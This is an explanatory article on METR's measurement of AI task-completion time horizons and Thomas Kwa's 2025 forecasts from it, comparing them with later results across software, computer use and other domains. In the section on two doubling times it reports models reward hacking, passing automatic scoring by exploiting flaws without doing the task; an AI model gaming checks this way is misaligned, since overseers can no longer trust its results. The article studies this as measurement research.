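# Thomas Kwa's 2025 LessWrong posts on extrapolating METR's AI time-horizon trend

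## What is METR's time horizon, and what did the 2025 paper extrapolate from it?

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, especially where their abilities might become dangerous. Its work includes testing models before their release, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026). It is best known for a chart of the length of software task an AI can complete. On 19 March 2025, METR reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the full method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and extrapolated the trend towards the point where an AI could do a month of a programmer's work.

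Thomas Kwa led the project with Ben West. Over the rest of 2025, Kwa kept discussing the result on LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI risk, in comments, short posts and one full-length post. Much of this writing concerns details of the method, such as whose time counts as the length of a task and how to get a date from a trend line.

### The trouble with benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Scores work well for comparing two models from the same year but poorly over longer periods, because developers improve their models until the best ones solve nearly every task (researchers call this saturation) and the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. David Rein, a co-author of the paper, said in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that people therefore judged progress over many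 years by informally comparing different benchmarks, observing that the tests of 2025 looked far harder than those of 2017. The project aimed to provide a measure of that progress that could be plotted over time.

Kwa and colleagues also objected that benchmark tasks are often artificial, and that designers often pick questions that current models fail, which skews any comparison with people. They added that a high score is weak evidence of what work a model could take over. The models of early 2025 beat experts on most exam-style questions, yet METR judged them unable to handle even remote executive assistance reliably. The proposed explanation was that AI agents (models that use tools and act through a series of steps) struggled to string many steps together, though they seldom lacked the knowledge for any single step. If that is right, the length of a task should predict whether a model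 can do it.

### Timing people

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three suites, which together make up what Kwa later called METR-HRS.

| Suite | Tasks | Time for a skilled human | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the file most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes) |
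| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Repair a language model after someone has scrambled its internal table of words |

METR wrote the SWAA tasks for this study. GPT-3, from 2020, fails every task in the other two suites, so the trend could not have reached back to 2019 without some very short tasks.

A task's length is the time skilled people need to complete it. METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and paid them bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than others. Its own staff did the SWAA tasks. The paper uses more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the figure. The researchers had to estimate the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks. For RE-Bench, people instead had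 a fixed eight hours, and a model succeeds if it matches the average score of those who spent seven to nine hours.

Leaving out failed attempts matters because only 286 of the 558 human attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. A task that defeats most people can look short if the few who complete it are quick. Kwa and colleagues thought this probably made them underestimate the models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the human timings and found that counting failed attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the slope of the trend is more reliable than the exact horizon of a particular model.

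The hired professionals also had no prior context for each task, so an hour on METR's scale means an hour of work for a newcomer. As a check, METR gave some of them real issues from one of its own code repositories. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Across the issues METR compared, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and AI agents' success rates fit the contractors' times, not the maintainers'.

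### From success rates to a horizon

Each model then attempts each task about eight times. It works inside a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and see their output. Code scores the outcome, and the researchers count each attempt as either a success or a failure. METR reported in March 2025 that the best models almost always succeeded on tasks that take people under four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that take people more than about four hours.

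To turn that pattern into one number, Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how sharply the probability of success falls each time the task length doubles. The fit finds the h and β that best match one model's record, with less weight on each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, exp(0) is 1, and the probability is one half. So h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

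Suppose a model has h = 90 minutes and β = 0.6. A three-hour task is one doubling above the horizon, so the predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + exp(0.6)), or about 35%. A 45-minute task is one doubling below the horizon, and the predicted rate is about 65%. At the 80% time horizon, β(log₂ h − log₂ t) equals the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, which is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, and halving 90 minutes 2.31 times gives about 18 minutes.

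Those values are close to those of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. METR estimated o3's 50% time horizon at 92 minutes and its 80% horizon at 20 minutes in its report on GPT-5, which tdo (2025) summarised on LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform*. The ratio between the two horizons depends only on the slope, β. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones, which corresponds to slopes between roughly 0.54 and 0.69. A model with a 50% time horizon of an hour and a half therefore reaches even 80% reliability only on tasks of about a quarter of an hour.

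The formula also assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption and estimated the relation from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and is close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

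### Not the time an AI can work alone

The chart circulated widely, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, notes that people often misinterpret it. The most common mistake is to think a two-hour time horizon means that an AI can work unattended for two hours. METR rejects this reading on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The two hours are the time a human needs for the task, which METR uses to indicate its difficulty. An agent that succeeds at such a task typically finishes several times faster than a person would, and an agent that runs all night does not necessarily have an eight-hour horizon.

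METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. Its idea of a long task is closer to debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

The 50% is an average across tasks, and a model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For many tasks of that length, then, rerunning the model would not help. The tasks are also well-defined, with a clear goal and a program to score the result, and most jobs do not consist of such tasks.

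### The trend, and a date for one month

The last step is to plot each model's time horizon against its release date. GPT-2, from 2019, has a horizon of 2 seconds. The later version of the paper adds models from spring 2025, including o3, which has a horizon of 110 minutes. On a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line, which means the horizon has grown exponentially, doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). The 80% time horizon is much shorter for every model but has grown at nearly the same rate, doubling every 204 days.

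Progress may have sped up in 2024. The doubling time falls to 143 days for that year's models alone, and to about three months if the very short SWAA tasks are also excluded. Four months is a reasonable rough estimate for the faster pace, though it is based on very few models.

Kwa and colleagues forecast when the trend line would reach 167 hours, a month of working time. They chose that target for two reasons. Richard Ngo, who had proposed measuring AI by task length in his writing on artificial general intelligence (AGI), argued that a system able to outdo most experts who are given a month for a task would surpass people at founding companies or making scientific discoveries. A month is also roughly when new employees' work starts to make up for the cost of training them, so an AI with that horizon might learn the context of a job as a person does. Kwa and colleagues added that their forecast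 covers only software tasks, a weaker condition than Ngo's.

The target is far outside the data, at more than five times the length of the longest task in the suite. Only 14 of the original tasks took people eight hours or more, according to METR's (2026) announcement of the enlarged Time Horizon 1.1 suite. METR has since added much longer tasks, most recently in the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

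If the trend continues at its historical pace, the time horizon will reach 167 hours around mid-2029. The paper's introduction gives a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031, while its discussion gives an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Kwa and colleagues tested how sensitive these dates were to different sources of error. They took one source at a time, altered the data at random 10,000 times, and recomputed the one-month date after each alteration. In separate sets of runs, they resampled the tasks, the models, or the attempts, or multiplied every task's length by a random factor as large as the differences between the people they had timed. They also varied technical settings of the curve fit. None of these changes moved the date very much, and the 80% interval was about two years wide.

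Fitting the line only to models from 2024 and 2025 made the date about 2.5 years earlier, according to METR's announcement. The later version of the paper gives a median date of 2027 or even late 2026 for that faster trend. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in it because it depends on seven models. They also said that most of their uncertainty came from outside the extrapolation, since resampling past data 10,000 times cannot show whether the trend will change or whether it holds for work unlike the tasks in the suite.

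### The arithmetic of doublings

Anyone can redo the extrapolation by hand. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 59 minutes. A month of work is 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, which is about 170 times as long. To reach a month, the best model's horizon therefore has to double log₂(170) = 7.4 times.

| Doubling time | Months needed | One-month horizon reached |
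|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 52 | June 2029 |
| 143 days | 35 | January 2028 |
| 4 months | 30 | August 2027 |

The first row agrees with the paper's central estimate. The August 2027 date falls almost a year before the paper's 80% interval begins, so an interval that narrow is justified only if the forecast should rely on the six-year trend rather than the recent one.

The extrapolated date depends little on the starting horizon and much more on the doubling time. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites a later METR figure of about 55 minutes for the same model, which postpones the date by about three weeks at seven months per doubling. Even a tenfold error in every measurement would shift the date by only about two years, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings. Kwa and colleagues illustrate the effect of the doubling time with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, eight doublings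 short of a month. At 218 days each, those doublings take 4.8 years. Halving o1's horizon would add 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would add 4.8.

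## What did Kwa predict after o3 was measured, and how did it turn out?

METR added o3 to its record on 16 April 2025. That month Kwa commented on LessWrong that o3 had a time horizon of about 1.5 hours, compared with 54 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and was above the long-term trend by a statistically significant margin. Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 less than two months earlier. At the long-term pace of one doubling every seven months, the time horizon would have grown from 54 minutes to only about 66 in that time.

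Kwa then extrapolated from the faster pace of the previous year. He wrote that if the horizon kept doubling every 3.5 months, it would reach 16 hours in another 12 months, and METR would no longer be able to measure it with HCAST, the suite that supplied nearly all of its longer tasks. His arithmetic is correct, since going from 1.5 hours to 16 takes about 3.4 doublings, or 12 months at that pace, which gives April 2026. At seven months per doubling, the same growth would take 24 months, until April 2027.

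One reader asked whether o3's result was due to its larger token budget. It could use up to 16 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), while Claude 3.7 was limited to 2 million. A METR employee replied that agents' performance seemed to level off well before 2 million tokens, so a larger budget would probably not have helped Claude much, but conceded that the limit might be out of date.

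### Two doubling times

Kwa also guessed that the trend would differ by type of task. He expected the time horizon to double every three to four months on well-defined tasks, meaning HCAST, RE-Bench and most other work that a program can score. On more realistic tasks, he expected it to double every seven months, in line with the long-term trend.

A 3.5-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 11 in a year, while a seven-month doubling time multiplies it by 3.3. If Kwa was right, the ratio of AI's horizon on scorable tasks to its horizon on realistic ones would more than triple every year, and METR's chart would become a steadily worse guide to what AI could do in a job.

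Another reader asked why the two should differ. Kwa's answer was reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. RL is easiest to apply where a program can tell success from failure, and Kwa thought it would at least work better on well-defined tasks. He offered three observations in support:

- In his daily work, the gap between what models could do on well-defined tasks and what they could do in METR's own codebase was growing.
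- A four-month doubling time was faster than progress in most other domains, realistic or not.
- Recent models were prone to reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing the task. This suggested that RL could teach behaviour of no use in realistic work.

Kwa called these intuitions, and the first is one programmer's experience of one codebase. Later data gave the mechanism some support. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models no external tools and is unlike most of what developers had been training for. But Epoch AI had only about a year of early data for that benchmark, so it could easily have missed a change.

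Kwa expected the split to end when AI developers got better at applying RL to realistic tasks or when RL hit diminishing returns, but he had no idea when either would happen.

### The road to 16 hours

For the first few months, the growth forecast for METR's suite looked too fast. The table compares measured horizons, in hours, with those each doubling time implies, starting from o3's 1.5 hours. It gives figures for both the original suite and Time Horizon 1.1, the enlarged suite METR introduced in January 2026.

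| Model | Release | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Forecast at 3.5 months | Forecast at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 | 10 | 3.9 |

On the suite in use at the time, GPT-5's time horizon was almost exactly on the seven-month trend line. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt took this as a sign that o3 might have been a one-time bump. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time for 2025 so far at 135 days but noted that progress since o3 had been closer to the historical average. He had expected RL to produce larger jumps than it did. He forecast a doubling about every 170 days for the next two years, which is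 between Kwa's two rates. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored below GPT-5, one commenter under tdko's posts concluded that the faster exponential had not held up.

Opus 4.5 brought the measurements back above the slow line. Between o3 and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about every 4.5 months on the original suite and every 5.2 months on the new one, both slower than Kwa's range.

Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, up from 170. All the added tasks come from HCAST, and the number of tasks in the suite that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also rewrote or dropped tasks that had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or that allowed reward hacking. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days (95% confidence interval 107 to 161), compared with 165 days on the old suite. For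 models released since 2024, it was 89 days, compared with 109.

Kwa's three to four months are 91 to 122 days, so his range sits between the two new figures. The agreement is good, but it is partly due to the choice of tasks. The new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper without any change in the models. METR thought the added tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. The 131-day figure also starts from GPT-4, whose horizon is about three and a half minutes, so it includes horizons between 2 and 30 minutes, a range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Horizons from o3 onwards are longer than 30 minutes.

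*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a LessWrong post about the new suite, treated the faster rate as real but temporary. It said growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizable share of developers' compute spending and could no longer grow faster than the rest of that spending. This resembles the diminishing returns that Kwa had named as one way his split could end.

By contrast, METR's next measurement, of Claude Opus 4.6, was above Kwa's fast line. METR first estimated the model's time horizon at 14.5 hours. In March 2026 it found a mistake in its regularization, a penalty in the curve fit that keeps the curve from following noise in the data. According to tdko, the correction lowered the 50% horizons of some recent models by 10 to 20% and slightly raised their 80% horizons. The corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, which was still above the fast line. The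 increase from o3's two hours on the same suite implies a doubling every 3.8 months.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be under about 15 hours. Two months into the year, Opus 4.6 was at 12 hours, and her forecast already looked too low (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra advised against taking the 12-hour figure literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If o3's figure is held fixed, the low end of that interval implies a doubling time of seven months since o3 and the high end implies less than two, so this measurement alone could not distinguish Kwa's fast rate from the old trend.

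Results for models released around the same time were just as uneven. Opus 4.6 had more than twice the time horizon of Opus 4.5, which was released two and a half months earlier. GPT-5.3-Codex, which METR added on the same day as Opus 4.6, had a shorter time horizon than its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite. Kwa had expected METR to hit that limit in April 2026, about a month earlier, while the seven-month trend would have put it a year too late.

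His forecast, however, was about the HCAST tasks of April 2025, and METR had since more than doubled the number of long tasks. With the original suite, METR would probably have become unable to measure the best models sooner. The added tasks were also less reliable than their number suggests, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the length of the other 26. ErnestScribbler raised the possibility that the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and cause the chart to understate recent growth. Outsiders cannot test this without more data from METR.

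METR then stopped adding points to the old chart. It released a replacement, Time Horizon 2, on 20 November 2026, with tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relayed a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

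If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon had doubled 4.7 times in the 19 months since o3, or once every four months. A seven-month doubling time would have given about 10 hours, and Greenblatt's 170-day doubling time would have given 15 to 25 hours, depending on the GPT-5 estimate used as the starting point. Changes to the task suite make these comparisons rough, but the gap between 10 and 40 hours is too large to be explained by the kind of shift that Time Horizon 1.1 produced. Kwa's forecast for well-defined tasks has held up well. The slowdown predicted for 2026 had not appeared by November.

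### Work without an automatic score

The forecast for realistic tasks is much harder to check, because METR's chart excludes most of them. In follow-up work, METR found that AI agents perform substantially worse under holistic scoring, in which a person judges whether the work as a whole is good enough, than under its automatic scoring. Agents can evidently pass an automatic check without doing the job well enough, which agrees with Kwa's impression of models in METR's codebase. But this shows only that there is a gap in ability, and Kwa claimed that the gap would widen.

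According to the full title of METR's November 2026 update, capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". Kinniment and colleagues tested models on open-ended work as well as on long tasks. In one exercise, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers graded the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Feedback on these tasks is slow or unclear, so they provide little training signal for RL.

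Press accounts of the evaluation designs disagree. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff considered none of them useful, while Faisal reported that no model cleared the bar. METR graded newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", a grade Newsroom America also quoted, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The wording implies that the models were weak at the task but had improved. Two grades a year apart are not enough to calculate a growth rate, and Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

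Results on the Remote Labor Index are evidence against Kwa's prediction. The benchmark gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often human judges consider the result at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

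METR's formula gives a rough way to relate these success rates to time horizons. If success on freelance projects falls with length as it does on METR's tasks, with a slope of 0.6, then thirteen months at seven months per doubling, or 1.9 doublings, would have raised 2.5% to about 7%. Even the two models at 21% scored three times that. Going from 2.5% to 41.3% in 1.9 doublings would take a slope about three times as steep as METR's. Steady progress at seven months per doubling therefore looks unlikely for this kind of work, but the calculation does not give an actual doubling time. Nobody has measured the slope for these projects, and a freelance job can be hard for reasons that have little to do with its length.

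OpenAI's figures cover tasks from its own research staff, which are closer to the work Kwa had in mind. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimated that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks (measured by how long a person would take) that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. With the same borrowed slope, one doubling of the time horizon in those seven months would have raised the success rate from 23% to about 35%. The actual rise corresponds to the horizon doubling every four months. But employees choose which tasks to give the agents, and if they learned over the summer which ones suit an agent, the success rate would rise even if the agents hadn't changed.

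In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same company's data. Naam found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models of 1 September, Naam put the extrapolation at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out to 12 minutes.

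This is the best support for Kwa's split, but it has weaknesses. METR never measured the long horizons in Naam's comparison, which were converted from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many benchmarks. Part of the gap may also come from different assumptions about who does the work, since METR's newcomers needed 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a person who already knows the project, that could account for much of the 33-fold difference. It would not explain the slow growth between June and October, but that evidence covers only four months at one company.

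None of these sources gives a doubling time for realistic tasks. Calculating one would require people to grade several generations of models on a fixed set of such tasks, with human completion times for each. Kwa's forecast is also hard to test, because he expected the split to end once developers learned to apply RL to realistic work but gave no date for that. The fast rise on freelance projects could mean that he was wrong about realistic tasks in April 2025, or that the split he described ended within the next year and a half.

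## Do AI systems improve at the same rate on other kinds of task?

METR measured its trend on software and research tasks, and AI's ability can differ greatly even between tasks that look alike. Chess programs overtook the best human players in 1997, Go programs in 2016, and poker programs between 2017 and 2019. To find out whether the rate of improvement on METR's tasks was unusual, Kwa estimated time horizons for other kinds of task from scores that other groups had published.

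### The first graph

Kwa first posted the comparison as a quick take, LessWrong's format for short notes. It put METR's suite next to five other sources of data:

- OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks on a desktop computer, such as duplicating a slide
- GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions
- AIME, an American mathematics contest for secondary-school students
- Video-MME, a set of questions about videos
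- records of how far Tesla's Full Self-Driving software drives before a person takes over

Four of the five had horizons roughly similar to software's, while OSWorld's was about 100 times shorter. Kwa guessed that models were good at taking in a lot of information but bad at acting coherently. Most work requires acting, so this might explain why AI could not yet do the average one-hour task in a real job. One reader thought poor vision and clumsy use of the mouse were more likely causes.

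Greenblatt noticed that the graph gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a time horizon of about 5,000 minutes, or more than 80 hours, on a video benchmark whose longest videos last an hour. Kwa had made a unit conversion error that inflated the video horizons 60-fold. Gemini's correct horizon was about 80 minutes.

Greenblatt had two other objections that fixing the units did not answer. Kwa had treated the length of a video as the time a person would need to answer a question about it, but Greenblatt thought a practised person could skip through an hour-long video and answer in five to ten minutes. He also pointed out that models scored almost as well on long videos as on short ones, which would make a horizon in minutes of video a poor measure of what a model can do. Kwa agreed with both points. One question he had looked at, about a video of 30 to 60 minutes, seemed answerable in about three minutes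 with a searchable transcript.

For the next version, Kwa used Epoch AI's question-by-question results where he could, and planned to separate the domains where longer tasks are clearly harder from those where they are not. He also adjusted for human failure by dividing the average time people take by the share who succeed, so if people take ten minutes on average and half of them succeed, the problem counts as a 20-minute task.

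The growth rates were also lower in the full post than in the first graph. In the graph, the horizon for mathematics contests had grown about 50-fold in a year and the horizon for Tesla's driving sixfold in three years, which means doubling about every 2 months and every 14 months. The full post gave doubling times of about 3 months and 20 months, each roughly 40% longer, though mathematics was still improving much faster than driving.

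### From a published score to a time horizon

Kwa's full comparison, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, came out on 14 July 2025 and drew on nine existing benchmarks. It kept METR's logistic curve and added a term for lucky guesses:

P(success) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here c is the probability of getting the right answer by guessing, included so that a model doesn't get credit for its guesses. The value is zero for free-response questions, 1/n for multiple-choice questions with n options, and 1/1000 for AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. For a four-option question exactly as long as the model's time horizon, the predicted success rate is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%.

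The curve comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate candidates' ability and the difficulty of questions. Nguyen and Fithian describe METR's method as an application of that theory in which the time a task takes humans helps predict its difficulty.

Some benchmarks publish scores for individual tasks or for groups of tasks, such as easy, medium and hard. For these, Kwa used maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the values of h and β that make the observed scores most probable. The scores show how fast success falls as tasks get longer, so the data can determine the slope as well as the horizon.

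Other benchmarks publish only one overall percentage for each model, which is not enough to determine both the horizon and β. Kwa therefore assumed that β was 0.6, roughly its average on METR-HRS, and solved for the horizon at which the predicted average score equals the actual one. On METR-HRS, this method gave horizons within a factor of two of the original estimates, and usually within 25%.

On other benchmarks the error can be much larger, especially for horizons far from the length of a typical task. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes people two minutes and a model succeeds on 90% of them. Assuming a slope of 0.6 gives the model a time horizon of 25 minutes, but the horizon is only 7 minutes if the true slope is 1.2, and more than five hours if it is 0.3. A model that scores 50% has a two-minute horizon whatever the slope.

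Kwa found an error of this kind on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The benchmark's slope is much steeper than 0.6, so the shortcut turned the high score of OpenAI's o4-mini into a far longer horizon than the detailed data supported.

Many of the human times were also rougher than METR's. For MATH, a set of contest problems, Kwa timed himself without a calculator and got 24 of 28 right. For LiveCodeBench, he relied on his memory of preparing for job interviews, when easy, medium and hard problems took him about 8, 20 and 40 minutes. METR advised readers to treat any single benchmark's result as noisy and give more weight to the overall pattern.

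### Similar growth from very different levels

| Kind of task | Data | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests and coding | GPQA Diamond, MATH, Mock AIME, LiveCodeBench, METR-HRS | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Tesla Full Self-Driving | Roughly similar to software in the first graph | About 20 months |
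| Questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

METR-HRS was in the middle of the fast group, with a horizon of about 100 minutes and a doubling time of about four months. Kwa therefore concluded that METR's software trend was probably not an outlier. He found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, though the exponential growth for Tesla's self-driving was slow.

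The 50-fold gap between computer use and software is log₂(50) = 5.6 doublings, or only about 23 months of growth at four months per doubling. METR accordingly described computer use as about two years behind the leading group. Computer use would need that long to reach the time horizon software had reached in 2025. If software's time horizon keeps growing equally fast, it will still be 50 times longer by then.

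METR expected that even in domains where AI could replace people only for seconds or minutes at a time, time horizons might grow to days or weeks within five years. For computer use, growing from two minutes to a 40-hour week requires 10.2 doublings, which would take about three and a half to five years if the horizon doubled every four to six months. The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving software would double only three times in five years.

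Driving needed its own method because a drive has no fixed end at which to score it. Kwa took the average distance between disengagements (moments when the human takes over) from a website that combines surveys with data from tracking apps. He converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. He then multiplied that time by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, because a system that fails at a constant rate has a 50% chance of failing within 0.69 times its average time between failures.

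Drivers may switch the system on only where they expect it to work, which would lengthen its apparent horizon. The data also cover only one company, which is a more serious problem. A commenter on the quick take argued that the leader in a field matters more than a competitor known for its delays, and Kwa agreed that Waymo was probably far ahead. Waymo published no usable record of disengagements. Kwa had seen figures such as one every 17,000 miles but did not trust them without a precise definition. The 20-month doubling time is therefore an estimate for Tesla's product, and self-driving as a whole may be improving much faster.

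### When longer tasks are not harder

A time horizon is useful only if longer tasks are harder for the model. METR suggested that many tasks have more steps as they get longer, and since each step can go wrong, failure becomes more likely. The philosopher Toby Ord noted that this reasoning implies an exponential decline in success with task length, rather than METR's logistic curve. Under either curve, success should fall substantially as tasks get longer.

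METR set a minimum slope of β = 0.25, at which doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28. Kwa left a benchmark out of the main analysis if more than half the models on it had a slope below that. At exactly 0.25, a model's 80% time horizon would be 47 times shorter than its 50% horizon, compared with about five times shorter at METR's usual slope, so a user could learn little from either horizon about which tasks to give the model.

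Video-MME failed the test. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, its success rate would drop below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. Questions about longer videos do not ask for more facts, so answering them need not take more steps.

Long videos might also contain a lot of irrelevant footage, and perhaps only the relevant footage makes a question harder. To check, METR ran OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, whose creators had marked the parts of each video needed for the answer. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by 0.87 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3. At the central estimate, even a thousandfold increase in relevant footage would lower the success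 rate by only about nine points, so irrelevant footage does not explain the weak relationship. METR had no data on how long humans took to answer questions about these videos, and left open whether those times would predict difficulty better.

On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did not do significantly worse on expensive jobs than on cheap ones. METR found this surprising because the skills seemed close to those in its own software tasks. It advised against calculating a "task value horizon" from such data and preferred to track the share of the available money a model earns or the percentage of jobs it completes.

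The relationship can also disappear as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, success depended strongly on human time for GPT-4 Turbo but only weakly for the much better Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that answers nearly every question correctly has too few failures to show what makes a question hard. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 96% on GPQA Diamond for that model, so the benchmark can no longer extend the science trend. Kwa had suggested FrontierMath as a future source of data because it had a much higher ceiling, but GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on its hardest tier.

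### Computer use by December 2026

Computer use was the only domain in the comparison with a very short horizon, so it was the best place to see whether a weak skill would keep improving or stall. The original OSWorld benchmark is no longer useful for testing this. An earlier essay, *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, put the best systems at a little over 40%, compared with about 73% for people, who took a median of 112 seconds per task. By August 2026, the top agent had reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of OSWorld's tasks, so there is little room for further gains.

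Some of the increase may also have little to do with using a graphical interface. Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks needed only a terminal, where the user types commands, and that scripts could replace much of the pointing and clicking in another 30%. A model's score could therefore rise because the model got better at programming. The maintainers also revised most of the instructions in July 2025, which makes comparisons with earlier scores unreliable.

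XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind OSWorld, released a much harder successor in June 2026. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim using receipts, emails and bank records, and handle a new email that changes the claim partway through. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent must pass every checkpoint in a task to complete it, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*.

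The best agent at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. By 5 December 2026, the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, a partner in the project, showed Claude Opus 5 at 44.3%.

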